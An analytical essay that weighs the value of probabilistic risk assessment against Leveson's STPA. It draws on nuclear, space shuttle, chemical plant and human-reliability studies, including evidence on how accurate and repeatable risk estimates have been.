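Many defenders of PRA attach little importance to its estimate of total risk. Apostolakis writes that analysts carry out an assessment to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most. He adds that experienced analysts become more suspicious the lower the reported probabilities are. According to Vesely and colleagues, anyone who looks only at the final numbers misses most of the useful information. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a symposium essay, the risk consultant Woody Epstein argues that quantification is not the goal and that analysts could use colours instead of numbers. In his view, people learn about a system by trying to assign values, combining them and questioning the results.

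If the total matters so little, Leveson's doubts about its accuracy are a weaker objection to probabilistic risk assessment. But anyone who defends it this way also has to show that engineers could not learn as much from a method without probabilities, such as STPA.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the Reactor Safety Study, American regulators judged reactor safety without calculating probabilities. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that designers listed the events they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and added equipment to cope with each. They left out the rest, such as a meteor strike. General Electric tried to calculate accident probabilities for the weapons reactors at Hanford in the 1950s, but could not get realistic results. Its engineers struggled to imagine all the paths to failure and did not know statistics, while its statisticians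 were unfamiliar with reactors.

Before the Reactor Safety Study, experts assumed that severe damage to a reactor core was extremely rare and would always be catastrophic. Apostolakis reports that the study estimated one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, or one every 100 to 1,000 years in a country with 100 reactors. This was much more frequent than experts had expected, but the study showed that the consequences would often be milder. The analysts also found a way, missed by traditional methods, for radioactive material to bypass the containment building, the structure meant to hold it in.

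In January 1979 the NRC accepted an independent review panel's findings and announced that it did not consider the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow. But it praised the study for mapping many accident sequences and making work on reactor safety more rational, and the NRC supported wider use of PRA. In effect, the NRC dropped the overall estimate but kept the rest of the analysis, much as defenders of the process would advise.

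Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident. However, the NRC's staff had made little use of it. A survey in late 1978 found only a few cases in which the study had played a substantive part in licensing. Engineers can learn a lot from an assessment without making any plant safer, so the process argument also depends on whether somebody acts on the findings.

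### The shuttle's power units and an airlock in Utah

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA commissioned a trial PRA of the shuttle's auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulic systems that moved its control surfaces. Garrick (1987) reported the results in *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment, Proof-of-Concept Study*. NASA's engineers had already examined the units qualitatively, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. They had identified 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. In the PRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability that these units would cause the loss of the shuttle or its crew. Two of the 20 were not on the critical list.

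Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that such a list is a poor guide to priorities because it rates a part by the consequences of its failure and by whether it has a backup, but not by how likely it is to fail. Suppose a single part would destroy the shuttle if it failed, but fails only once in a million flights. Suppose also that one of two redundant pumps fails once in 100 flights, and the other then fails one time in ten, so that both are lost once in 1,000 flights. The single part gets the more serious rating, although the pumps are 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster. The list for the whole shuttle also grew from 2,369 items to 4,686 in the review after *Challenger*, and NASA could not give thousands of items priority.

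Analysts assessed the Army's chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, while it was still under construction. They found that the largest risk to workers came from an airlock that fed one of the furnaces, where vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite. Engineers added a vent before the plant went into use, and the operators limited how long any item could stay in the airlock.

The American nuclear industry provides further evidence. In 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The operators relied on PRA, and the NRC's later summary of these Individual Plant Examinations recorded hundreds of improvements, many of them to procedures. NASA (2002) also says in a guide for its managers that PRA has repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best safety experts had missed. But the plant examinations had no comparison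 group. Operators who had looked just as hard without calculating probabilities might have found many of the same problems.

### Which benefits need the numbers?

Someone had to realize that vapour could collect in the airlock, but they did not need a probability to see the danger. Once they saw it, a vent and a time limit were sensible whatever the exact risk. The same is true of the release path that bypassed containment. Both cases fit Leveson's advice to fix a known flaw instead of measuring it.

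Numbers may still help analysts find such flaws. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a review of NASA's safety work after *Challenger*, argues that the discipline of quantification reveals major problems. An organization that wants to call a risk acceptable has to show that its evidence supports the figure. An analyst who has to estimate the probability that a backup valve will fail has a reason to ask what the valve depends on. The argument is plausible, but an STPA can prompt the same question without calculation.

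Epstein's colours would not be enough for ranking, however. The finding about the power units depended on estimating how likely each scenario was and adding the results. An analyst who has marked two failures "unlikely" cannot tell from the colours whether both happening together is less likely than a third marked "very unlikely", or whether fifty green scenarios add up to more than a single red one.

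Engineers also need numbers when a safety measure creates a new danger. The power units ran on hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode if it leaks. Each extra unit made a total loss of hydraulic power less likely but added a possible source of leaks. Suppose, with invented figures, that another unit would cut the chance of losing all hydraulic power from 10 in 100,000 flights to 2, while raising the chance of a fatal fire by 5 in 100,000. NASA should add the unit, because it removes more risk than it creates. If the chance of a fatal fire rose by 10 in 100,000 instead, the unit would make the shuttle more dangerous. An STPA could identify both hazards, but it would not show which change was larger. The engineers do not need to know the total risk of a shuttle flight for this choice.

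### How far a ranking can be trusted

Vesely and colleagues argue that the relative importance of contributors is usually less uncertain than the total risk. This is true of errors that affect every scenario equally. For example, if every estimate is ten times too low, the total is too, but the ranking of the contributors does not change.

Other errors change how the risks rank. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in 2000 that nuclear risk assessments assumed workers were far less likely to make mistakes than operating experience showed. Suppose an assessment estimates that an equipment failure will happen 4 times in 100,000 years and an accident caused by a worker's mistake once. If workers make such mistakes ten times as often as the analysts assumed, the second accident is the more likely one, and a plant that followed the assessment has given priority to the less likely one.

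Omissions do even more harm. Suppose the scenarios missing from the study of the power units, such as design errors and bad management, carried as much risk as all those it included. The 20 leading scenarios would then account for 49.5% of the risk instead of 99%. NASA would still have good reason to work on them, but it would be badly mistaken to think that fixing them would remove almost all the risk.

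PRA is most dangerous when managers use its rankings to remove safeguards. Apostolakis describes three phases in an industry's use of PRA. Safety staff are sceptical at first, then act on newly discovered weaknesses, and finally relax requirements that the analysis shows add little or nothing to safety. The last phase began in American nuclear regulation in 1998. But a safeguard against a danger outside the model will appear to add nothing. In the Air Force system described earlier, the assessors had not considered that the indicator lights might be wrong. A rule that operators must check the pressure before trusting the lights would barely have changed the calculated risk, though it might have prevented the explosion.

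Apostolakis answers that decisions are risk-informed. The NRC's 1995 policy made PRA subordinate to defence in depth, the practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails, and he stresses that the traditional requirements remain largely intact. This protects against omissions, but it also means that some of the safety of the final decision comes from rules that engineers developed without PRA. Apostolakis acknowledges that no formal method exists for combining PRA results with the traditional requirements, so decision-makers have to use their judgment.

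### STPA beside fault trees

If PRA is valuable mainly because it helps people discover how systems fail, it should be compared with other ways of discovering this. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014), by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and compared the results with the fault trees used in the spacecraft's design and certification. STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault trees, along with causes they had missed. The comparison is more detailed than the workshop claims in Leveson's handbook, but Leveson, who invented STPA, helped make it.

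Abdulkhaleq and Wagner reported a more independent test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015). They had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA, the part-by-part method NASA had used on the power units) to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a collision avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took the students longer. But in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system.

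These studies favour STPA for finding software and design hazards, which weakens any defence of PRA based only on finding hazards. They do not show which method leads to safer systems or test how well engineers chose between the hazards they found.

### An explosion outside the risk contours

A ranking also affects which places people overlook. In *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, Keith Miller (2022) describes an explosion at an onshore oil and gas plant where he was the lead safety engineer. He had spent ten years developing risk models for the plant and for 20 offshore installations. The explosion killed no one, but it destroyed a water treatment building in a corner of the site, outside the risk contours (lines on a map showing how the calculated risk falls with distance from the hazardous equipment). A fault in a separator vessel had let liquid hydrocarbons into the water system.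 Gas collected in the building, and a heater ignited it, because nobody had expected to need explosion-proof electrical equipment there.

Miller calls the models a root cause of the accident because they focused attention on the areas with the most equipment. Looking back over his career, he concluded that quantified assessment had never taught him anything he did not already know. An engineer puts a belief into a model, runs it, and takes the result as confirmation of that belief.

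His account shows that a model can miss an accident that is easy to understand afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the model caused the accident, since engineers without a model might also have assumed that a building full of water was safe. His broader conclusion is hard to reconcile with the two power unit scenarios missing from NASA's critical list, or with the airlock at Tooele. The conflict may be partly because the models he criticizes give each category of equipment a standard failure frequency. An analyst can build such a model largely by counting vessels and pumps, without asking how liquid might get from one system into another. The process argument applies only to assessments in which someone looks for such paths.

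People who value PRA also make complaints like Miller's. A summary of an oil industry paper, JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, describes a mismatch between risk management on paper and real conditions, and proposes turning the assessment into a tool for everyday management. Epstein, though enthusiastic about PRA, thinks that nuclear risk models have become too large for anyone to review, and that people use them for numbers rather than insight.

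Epstein also gives a reason to worry about the scenarios at the bottom of a ranking. When he was assessing the shuttle's engine software in 1991, his colleague Herbert Hecht told him that code that seldom runs fails more often than code that runs constantly. Testing removes the common faults, so the remaining failures in a well-tested program tend to be severe and to come from rare conditions. Epstein believes the same is true of well-run plants, though he offers no plant data. He wants some staff to use the risk model to question its assumptions and try unlikely combinations of events. This would be a good use of a PRA, but it is nearly the opposite of focusing on the top 20 scenarios.

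### Telling a good assessment from a bad one

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), three computer scientists at the University of York, replied directly to Apostolakis in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*. They believe that a well-executed assessment probably does help people design safer systems, and suggest that several assessments of one system could each provide useful insights while disagreeing wildly about the total risk. But they object that nobody has shown the benefit to be worth the cost. Practitioners think that quantifying risk helps them, but they have no controlled comparison to check this against. Usefulness alone is a poor defence of a technique as elaborate and expensive as PRA, because the money might do more good elsewhere.

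They also question peer review, the safeguard on which Apostolakis relies most. Defenders of PRA tend to blame its failures on bad assessments, so they need a dependable way to recognize a good one. Rae and colleagues call this task "itself a black art", because the errors are often subtle. Apostolakis reports that reviews had a significant effect on the Tooele assessment and on one for the International Space Station. The NRC, however, found the original peer review of the Reactor Safety Study inadequate, and the later panel reported that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms. That panel did expose the understated margins of error, but almost three years after the study's final report came out.

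To make reviews more dependable, Rae and colleagues compiled a list of flaws and sorted them into levels. An assessment is at the lowest level if its report does not explain what the analysts did. It is at the next level if its flaws create more uncertainty than the assessment was meant to measure. These flaws include assuming that a system is safe when it behaves as designed, which Leveson warns against, and leaving out software or organizational failures without saying so in the scope.

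Rae and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a hypothesis. Even a better review would not show that the calculations are worth their cost. Researchers could test this by giving comparable teams the same system and budget, having only some of them calculate probabilities, and comparing the hazards the teams found and the changes they recommended. Rae and colleagues searched the literature for such evidence and found that no one had tested the claim scientifically.

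## Do people who refuse numbers make the same judgments out of sight?

Rae and colleagues wanted evidence that engineers who calculate probabilities do better than engineers who do not. Apostolakis argues that both groups judge probabilities, but only one writes them down. In traditional safety analysis, he says, engineers start with a possible failure, such as a pump that stops, and work out what would follow. If they find the result unacceptable, they may add a second pump or widen a safety margin, the gap between the load a part normally carries and the load that breaks it. They want to make an accident less likely, "without knowing quantitatively by how much". A plant that meets the resulting requirements poses no "undue risk", but nobody states how much risk would be undue.

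Although Apostolakis was answering other critics, his argument also bears on Leveson, who wants engineers to set priorities without estimating probabilities.

Two structures with the same safety margin can have very different chances of failing. In an invented example, two beams each carry 100 tonnes on average and break at 200. The standard deviation of the load is 10 tonnes on the first beam and 40 on the second. If both loads follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds 200 tonnes about once in 160 loadings on the second beam, and less than once in a billion trillion on the first. An engineer who considers the same margin adequate for both has made a judgment about how much the loads vary, perhaps without noticing.

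### What readers understand by "unlikely"

People who avoid numbers often use words such as "unlikely" or "remote" instead. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) reproduces two scales that include "remote". In the US military's scale, it means "Unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". In a scale that the Aerospace Corporation recommends for spacecraft, it means a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

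In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well readers recover a writer's intended meaning. They gave 924 people, just over half of them from Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. An official standard assigns a range to each probability phrase in the sentences, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". The participants stated the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers had in mind. An answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely", for example, would share 10 percentage points with the official range out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

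The average overlap was 32% with words alone. It rose to 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase, but only to about 40% when readers had to click on a table or hover over the phrase to see the range, and more than half of those readers never did. "Unlikely" matched worst of the four phrases tested.

The participants were members of the public, and engineers who share a written scale may understand each other better. But Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters were trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, and their interpretations still varied as much as other people's when the context changed. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, found a similar problem in 23 interviews about risk management in the US Department of Defense. A military office and its contractor might define "low probability"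 differently and so disagree about which risks to deal with first.

The words people choose for a probability also depend on what they expected beforehand. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the traveller was going to Calcutta tended to choose terms such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought the destination was Honolulu preferred terms such as "quite unlikely". An assessor who expects an aircraft to be safe might likewise choose a more reassuring word for the same chance of an accident than an assessor who doesn't.

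Words can also affect what readers think about next. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small possibility" to mean about 15%. But when they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". Calling an accident "unlikely" could therefore lead engineers to think of reasons it would not happen when they are supposed to be looking for ways it could.

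This research supports putting numbers beside words, but it does not count against Leveson in particular, because she makes much the same complaint about the vague categories in the risk matrix. A fairer test of the hidden-judgment argument is whether her own alternative relies on unstated likelihoods.

### Scoring the controls instead

In her 2019 paper, Leveson keeps the word "likelihood" but defines it as the strength of the potential controls on a hazard. She suggests ranking designs that eliminate the cause highest, then designs that make the cause rarer or control it, then measures that detect the cause and limit its effects, and finally training and procedures alone.

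Leveson acknowledges that this ranking assumes that controls affect how likely a hazard is. She thinks this assumption is better than relying on old hardware failure rates while either omitting other causes or inventing probabilities for them "out of thin air". She therefore claims to have a better way to judge likelihood, not to have done without it.

She also uses numbers. For a NASA study of crewed space exploration, experts rated the cost, difficulty and effectiveness of mitigating each hazard. Engineers had generated hundreds of possible mission designs, so a computer combined these ratings with each hazard's severity to give every design a single safety score.

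Gregorian and Yoo, whose master's thesis at MIT Leveson supervised, developed her ranking into a score for the military's risk matrix. They call it "mitigation effectiveness" and describe it as a "proxy for probability". A design that makes the cause rarer earns 3 points, detection with a response earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Each kind of measure counts only once, so the total runs from 0 to 6, with a separate category for causes that engineers have eliminated. The thesis then pairs each total with one of the military's likelihood levels:

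| Points | Effectiveness | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Least effective | Frequent |
| 1 | Somewhat effective | Probable |
| 2–3 | Moderately effective | Occasional |
| 4–5 | Very effective | Remote |
| 6 | Most effective | Improbable |

Gregorian and Yoo would rather use the score without these levels. They included the levels to comply with the military standard, because some organizations may be unwilling to give up probability.

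They tried the method on an imagined future helicopter. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls, fails to make a necessary input at a critical moment and loses control. They proposed a system that monitors the aircraft and warns the pilot, an emergency system that acts if the pilot does not respond, and better training. The two systems count as detection with a response, so together they earn 2 points. Training adds 1, and the total of 3 makes the measures "moderately effective". The matching likelihood level is "occasional", which the military defines as "Likely to occur sometime in the life of an item".

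The analysis includes no estimate of how often pilots would misunderstand the controls. A scenario in which faulty wiring blocks the pilot's command also scores 3, because the proposed remedy is a redundant design. Both scenarios therefore count as "occasional", even if one would happen a hundred times as often as the other.

The points also reflect a judgment about how well each kind of measure works. On this scale, a redundant design earns as many points as a warning and training combined. Gregorian and Yoo mention a steeper scale of 1, 5 and 15 points, on which the design would earn 15 and the other two measures together only 6. They chose the simpler scale because it is easier to use and because it is hard to say how much more effective one kind of measure is than another. They are open about this choice, but an engineer who sees only the final matrix would not know that they had to make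 one.

The boldest judgment concerns a pilot who is incapacitated and falls against the controls. The proposed measures are a system that monitors the pilot, remote control from outside the aircraft and automatic flight. The usual arithmetic gives them 5 points, which corresponds to "remote". Gregorian and Yoo instead classify the scenario as eliminated by the three measures together, a category the military standard reserves for hazards "incapable of occurrence". In effect, they assign a probability of zero to an accident that could still happen if the protective systems failed.

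### The better-controlled hazard can be the greater risk

Consider two hazards on an invented aircraft, either of which destroys it if the control fails. Hazard A arises once in 10,000 flights, and the only protection is a procedure that crews get wrong one time in ten. Hazard B arises on every tenth flight, but an interlock, a device that blocks the dangerous action, fails only once in 1,000 times. The expected losses per flight are

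A: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

B: 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

Hazard B is much better controlled than hazard A, but ten times as risky. On Leveson's ranking, A has the weakest kind of control and B the second strongest. On the scale in the thesis, A's procedure scores 1 point and B's interlock scores 3. Engineers who followed either ranking would work on A first. Halving the risk from A would prevent one loss in 200,000 flights, while halving the risk from B would prevent one in 20,000.

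Ranking hazards by their controls alone amounts to assuming equal exposure, meaning that every hazard arises equally often. The order can still be right when exposures differ somewhat. Because the interlock is 100 times as reliable as the procedure, A is the greater risk as long as B arises less than 100 times as often as A, but in the example B arises 1,000 times as often. Engineers who put A first are therefore relying on a judgment about exposure, whether or not they have thought about it.

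Leveson makes a similar criticism of the official assessment of the naval vessel that later hit a submarine. She points out that the likelihood of a loss can depend heavily on conditions outside the system when a failure occurs, and that risk matrices usually ignore those conditions. Her suggested ranking of controls also leaves them out. But she allows for more sophisticated versions of the ranking, and engineers could add a rough estimate of exposure and keep the rest of her method.

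### The case for leaving the number out

Engineers can see the benefit of removing a hazard without estimating its likelihood. Gregorian and Yoo give the example of a helicopter with two main rotors on the same axis, which needs no tail rotor, so tail rotor failure cannot make it crash. The designers would need to compare likelihoods only if the new layout cost much more or introduced new hazards.

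Early in a project, designers may have little to base an estimate on. Rising and Leveson maintain that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before detailed design, or at any stage if the system depends heavily on software. They cite a finding that engineers make 70–80% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. On real projects, analysts have often wrongly dismissed hazards at that stage as marginal or extremely unlikely. A ranking of possible controls at least draws on something the designers can already consider.

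But designers often know more about exposure than about failure rates. Every flight ends with a landing, and a rescue helicopter will meet bad weather more often than one that carries tourists. In the example of hazards A and B, given the failure rates of the two controls, exposure estimates accurate to within a factor of three would have been enough to rank B first.

Ranking risks also commits a person to less than giving a number does. A manager who works on B before A, when the two would cost the same to reduce, is acting as if B is the greater risk, but is not committed to a probability of one in 10,000 or any other figure. The hidden-judgment argument therefore shows that people who refuse numbers often compare likelihoods, but not that they are withholding precise probabilities. Others can still reasonably ask them to state and explain the comparison.

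The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a more basic reason for caution. In *From the casino to the jungle* (2009), he argues that real decisions are usually more like entering a jungle with unknown dangers than playing roulette with known odds. He uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the mistake of proceeding as if reliable probabilities were available for every outcome. He thinks that safety factors and multiple barriers avoid this mistake and so handle uncertainty better than PRA, which he considers useful only alongside other methods.

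The first beam illustrates his point. Its calculated chance of failure, less than one in a billion trillion, follows correctly from the normal distribution, but nobody should believe it, because a bad batch of steel or a misread drawing is far more likely. The margin gives some protection against such mistakes even if nobody has thought of them, so it is more than a restated probability. But to choose a beam twice as strong as the average load requires, rather than three times as strong, an engineer needs some view of how large the mistakes are likely to be.

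Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. For this reason, staff at a Canadian intelligence unit described by Wintle and colleagues at first resisted adding figures to phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Over eight years they got used to the figures, which also drew more attention to the analysts' judgments. This is encouraging, although the account comes from the person who promoted the scheme. The unit's scale would not suit most safety work, because almost every serious hazard would round to 0/10.

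Scores that avoid probability can be just as misleading. Gregorian and Yoo rate how severe an accident would be after each proposed measure, from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, then average the ratings and round down. For the pilot who misunderstands the controls, the ratings are 4, 3 and 2, so the result is 3, or "marginal". Suppose engineers add a fourth measure, rated 1 because it makes the accident rarer but no less severe. The average falls to 2.5 and the result worsens to 2, or "critical", even though the helicopter is safer.

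### When a refusal hides a judgment

One way to test whether a decision depends on likelihood is to ask whether it would change if the hazard arose 1,000 times as often. The decision to correct the wiring behind the Air Force system's misleading indicator lights would not, because the correction is cheap and sensible either way. Engineers who make it without estimating a probability have skipped a judgment they did not need. But the order in which they deal with hazards A and B would change, and so might a decision to rely on training alone because a better design is expensive. Those decisions depend on a judgment of likelihood, and refusing to discuss it only makes it harder to challenge.

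Deciding to stop looking for hazards is also hard without some view of likelihood. Gregorian and Yoo observe that analysts using STPA could in theory keep generating scenarios indefinitely, limited only by their time and creativity. A team may stop because its budget has run out, without having judged the remaining dangers to be small, but whoever then approves the aircraft for flight has accepted those dangers.

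If analysts wrote down their estimate of exposure to each hazard they had found, others could check it. Hazard B would arise about 100 times in the first 1,000 flights, while the interlock would probably not fail at all. If the designers had expected B only once in 10,000 flights, then at ten flights a day crew reports would reveal the mistake within weeks, probably long before the first accident.

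## How accurate and repeatable have the numbers been?

Crew reports can quickly correct an estimate of something that happens every few weeks, but the accidents that matter most in a PRA are too rare to check this way. Rae and colleagues observe that if an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that it was right. Researchers have therefore tested the numbers by comparing estimates with the combined record of many flights or plants, giving several teams the same plant to assess, and asking experts questions with known answers.

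### The space shuttle

The most notorious estimate for the space shuttle, one loss in 100,000 flights, was badly wrong. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million. But NASA's experts reached such figures without a formal analysis, so the failure is weak evidence about PRA.

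Apostolakis points to an early probabilistic risk assessment of the space shuttle, whose analysts were 90% confident that the risk lay between one loss in 230 flights and one in 76. He considers this the right order of magnitude. The actual rate, two losses in 113 flights or about one in 56, was worse than the top of the range, but two losses are too few to show that the range was wrong. NASA would have had a 44% chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights if the true risk had been one in 76, and a 9% chance if it had been one in 230.

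The comparison favours the PRA a little, because its analysts finished in 1995, nine years after *Challenger*, and knew about that loss. Only later flights are a fair test, and NASA flew about 70 of them before it retired the shuttle in 2011, losing *Columbia*. One loss in about 70 flights fits the PRA's range, but it would also fit any estimate from one in 20 to one in 1,000.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of a loss on each flight at different stages of the programme. They put it at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 by the end. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after the two accidents had shown NASA what the main dangers were. At one in ten, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without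 a loss, so either it was lucky or the estimate is too high. Still, the early figure reflects dangers that NASA understood only later. A PRA of the first flight would probably have missed some of them, which supports Leveson's doubts about numbers for new designs.

### Damaged reactor cores

Nuclear power has a longer record, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. If the Reactor Safety Study's range of one core damage event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years applied to all power reactors, the expected number of such events would be between 0.2 and 2. There have been three accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The chance of three or more would have been 32% at the pessimistic end of the range and about one in 900 at the optimistic end.

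People disagree about how to count meltdowns. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five events, or one in 4,000 reactor-years, while counting accidents gives one in about 6,700. Counting reactors is the right way to estimate the average frequency per reactor, but a statistical test that treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent exaggerates the evidence, because one tsunami caused them all. Some critics also include about half a dozen partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, which raises the frequency to about one in 1,800.

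The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted. The Reactor Safety Study examined American plants, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. American power reactors have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 5,000 reactor-years. Even at the optimistic end, one in 100,000 per reactor-year, there would have been a 5% chance of an accident in that time, so the American record alone can't rule out that rate.

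Assessments of newer plants often give frequencies far below one in 100,000. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the world record rules out the industry's figures with high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety between regions and periods. An estimate for one modern plant is not a prediction about all the world's reactors, so the world record does not test the lowest figures. The plants those figures describe have not run long enough to test them either.

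Vesely and colleagues suggest comparing PRAs instead with precursors, which are incidents that could have led to core damage but did not. Precursors are common enough for statistics. In their letter, they maintain that PRA results are generally consistent with history if the comparison uses the right definition of failure and allows for uncertainty. A good match on precursors supports a PRA's estimates for the early steps of an accident scenario, but analysts still have to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards fail.

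### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Researchers can check whether different teams get similar estimates of an accident's frequency, even when the true frequency is unknown. If two teams' estimates differ a thousandfold, at least one estimate is badly wrong.

Leveson wrote in 2019 that scientific evaluations of PRA had given "poor results each time", and cited two works. One is her own textbook, *Safeware* (1995), for which she gives neither a page nor the name of a study. Readers can't weigh this evidence without finding the experiment the textbook relies on.

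Her other citation is to a real test, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven European teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams visited the site, shared the same documents and could question the staff. Each team identified hazards in its own way, and all seven also analysed a common set of scenarios. Six teams estimated frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent things had to go wrong.

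The estimates for eleven common accidents differed by factors of 12 to about 25,000. The largest gap was for the arm that connects a truck to the plant during unloading. One team expected it to break or come loose once in about 270 years, and another once in nearly seven million. Some of the variation came from simple differences in assumptions and data. For one pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres and disagreed about how much of the year it was in use. They also took failure rates from different databases, or different figures from the same database.

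The teams also disagreed about consequences. Five of them calculated how far from the plant a permanent resident would face a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, and their average distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. A planner deciding where to allow new houses could reach very different decisions depending on which team had done the work. The six teams that calculated frequencies did all agree that the risk exceeded the tolerable level, but this was an easy case because the organizers had invented a dense population near the plant to bring out differences between the teams.

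"Poor results" therefore fairly describes how repeatable the numbers were. The project did not test accuracy directly, because nobody knew the true frequencies. Rae and colleagues reviewed this and similar exercises and reported that differences of more than a thousandfold were common and that some reached a millionfold. They concluded that the totals from quantified risk assessment are generally not accurate enough for the decisions people base on them.

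The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had run four earlier exercises on nuclear plants, covering system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events (Poucet, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, 1991). In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, 1988).

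*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* reports an experiment on Leveson's own method (STPA) and two others that examine whole systems. It measured how consistently analysts identified the same risks when they repeated an analysis, and how well their findings matched a reference list. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. Missing a hazard on one attempt and finding it on the next is a different fault from giving inconsistent frequencies, but it means that avoiding numbers is not enough to make an analysis repeatable.

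### Predicting what crews will do

Predictions of human error are easier to test than predictions of a plant explosion, because researchers can put real crews in a simulator. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the largest such test of human reliability analysis (HRA), the part of a PRA that estimates how often people make mistakes. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often control room crews would fail at specified tasks. Fourteen licensed crews then faced the emergencies in a simulator in Norway, without knowing beforehand what would happen. The evaluators did not see the crews' results until they had finished reviewing the predictions.

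In one emergency, the reactor lost its normal supply of cooling water and two of the three water level indicators gave false readings. The crews had to start an emergency method of cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Seven of the ten crews with usable results started too late. Most of the teams had estimated a failure probability above 10%, but many of their estimates were still too low. If the true probability had been 10%, the chance of seven or more failures in ten would have been about one in 100,000.

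Even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically spanned a factor of ten in this type of emergency and up to a factor of 100 in another, a leaking steam generator tube. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator could not correct the results by adding a fixed margin.

Most teams of analysts also erred in the other direction, by being too pessimistic about whether a crew would recover from a first failure. All the crews that started the emergency cooling late still did so before the core would have suffered damage. The teams' methods assumed that a crew that has failed once is likely to fail again, but the crews received new information as the emergency developed. A PRA multiplies the chance of the first failure by the chance that the crew does not recover, so the two errors would partly cancel out. This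 may make the total more accurate, but the PRA would still mislead a manager who used it to decide which part of the crews' training to improve.

The simulator could not test small probabilities. When all 14 crews succeeded at a task, the result was consistent with a failure probability anywhere from about 0.01% to 13%. Different teams also used different methods, so the experiment could not fully separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team using it.

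### Are ranges and rankings more reliable?

Faced with such disagreement, Vesely and colleagues would rely on ranges and rankings instead of single figures.

A range helps only if it is wide enough. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, in one of the earlier European exercises the error ranges each team gave were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' point values. The teams had allowed for uncertainty in their data, but not for the possibility that another competent team would model the same system differently. An organization that wants a realistic range could hire more than one team and treat their disagreement as part of the uncertainty, though this multiplies the cost.

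The evidence on rankings is somewhat better. Lauridsen and colleagues report good agreement on ranking among the six ASSURANCE teams that estimated frequencies. All six thought a truck's tank was the least likely thing to burst, and four ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as most likely. But this agreement is about the two ends of the list. One team ranked the rupture of a 10-inch pipe as the most likely accident and the failure of the unloading arm only seventh, while another team ranked the same pipe rupture second from last.

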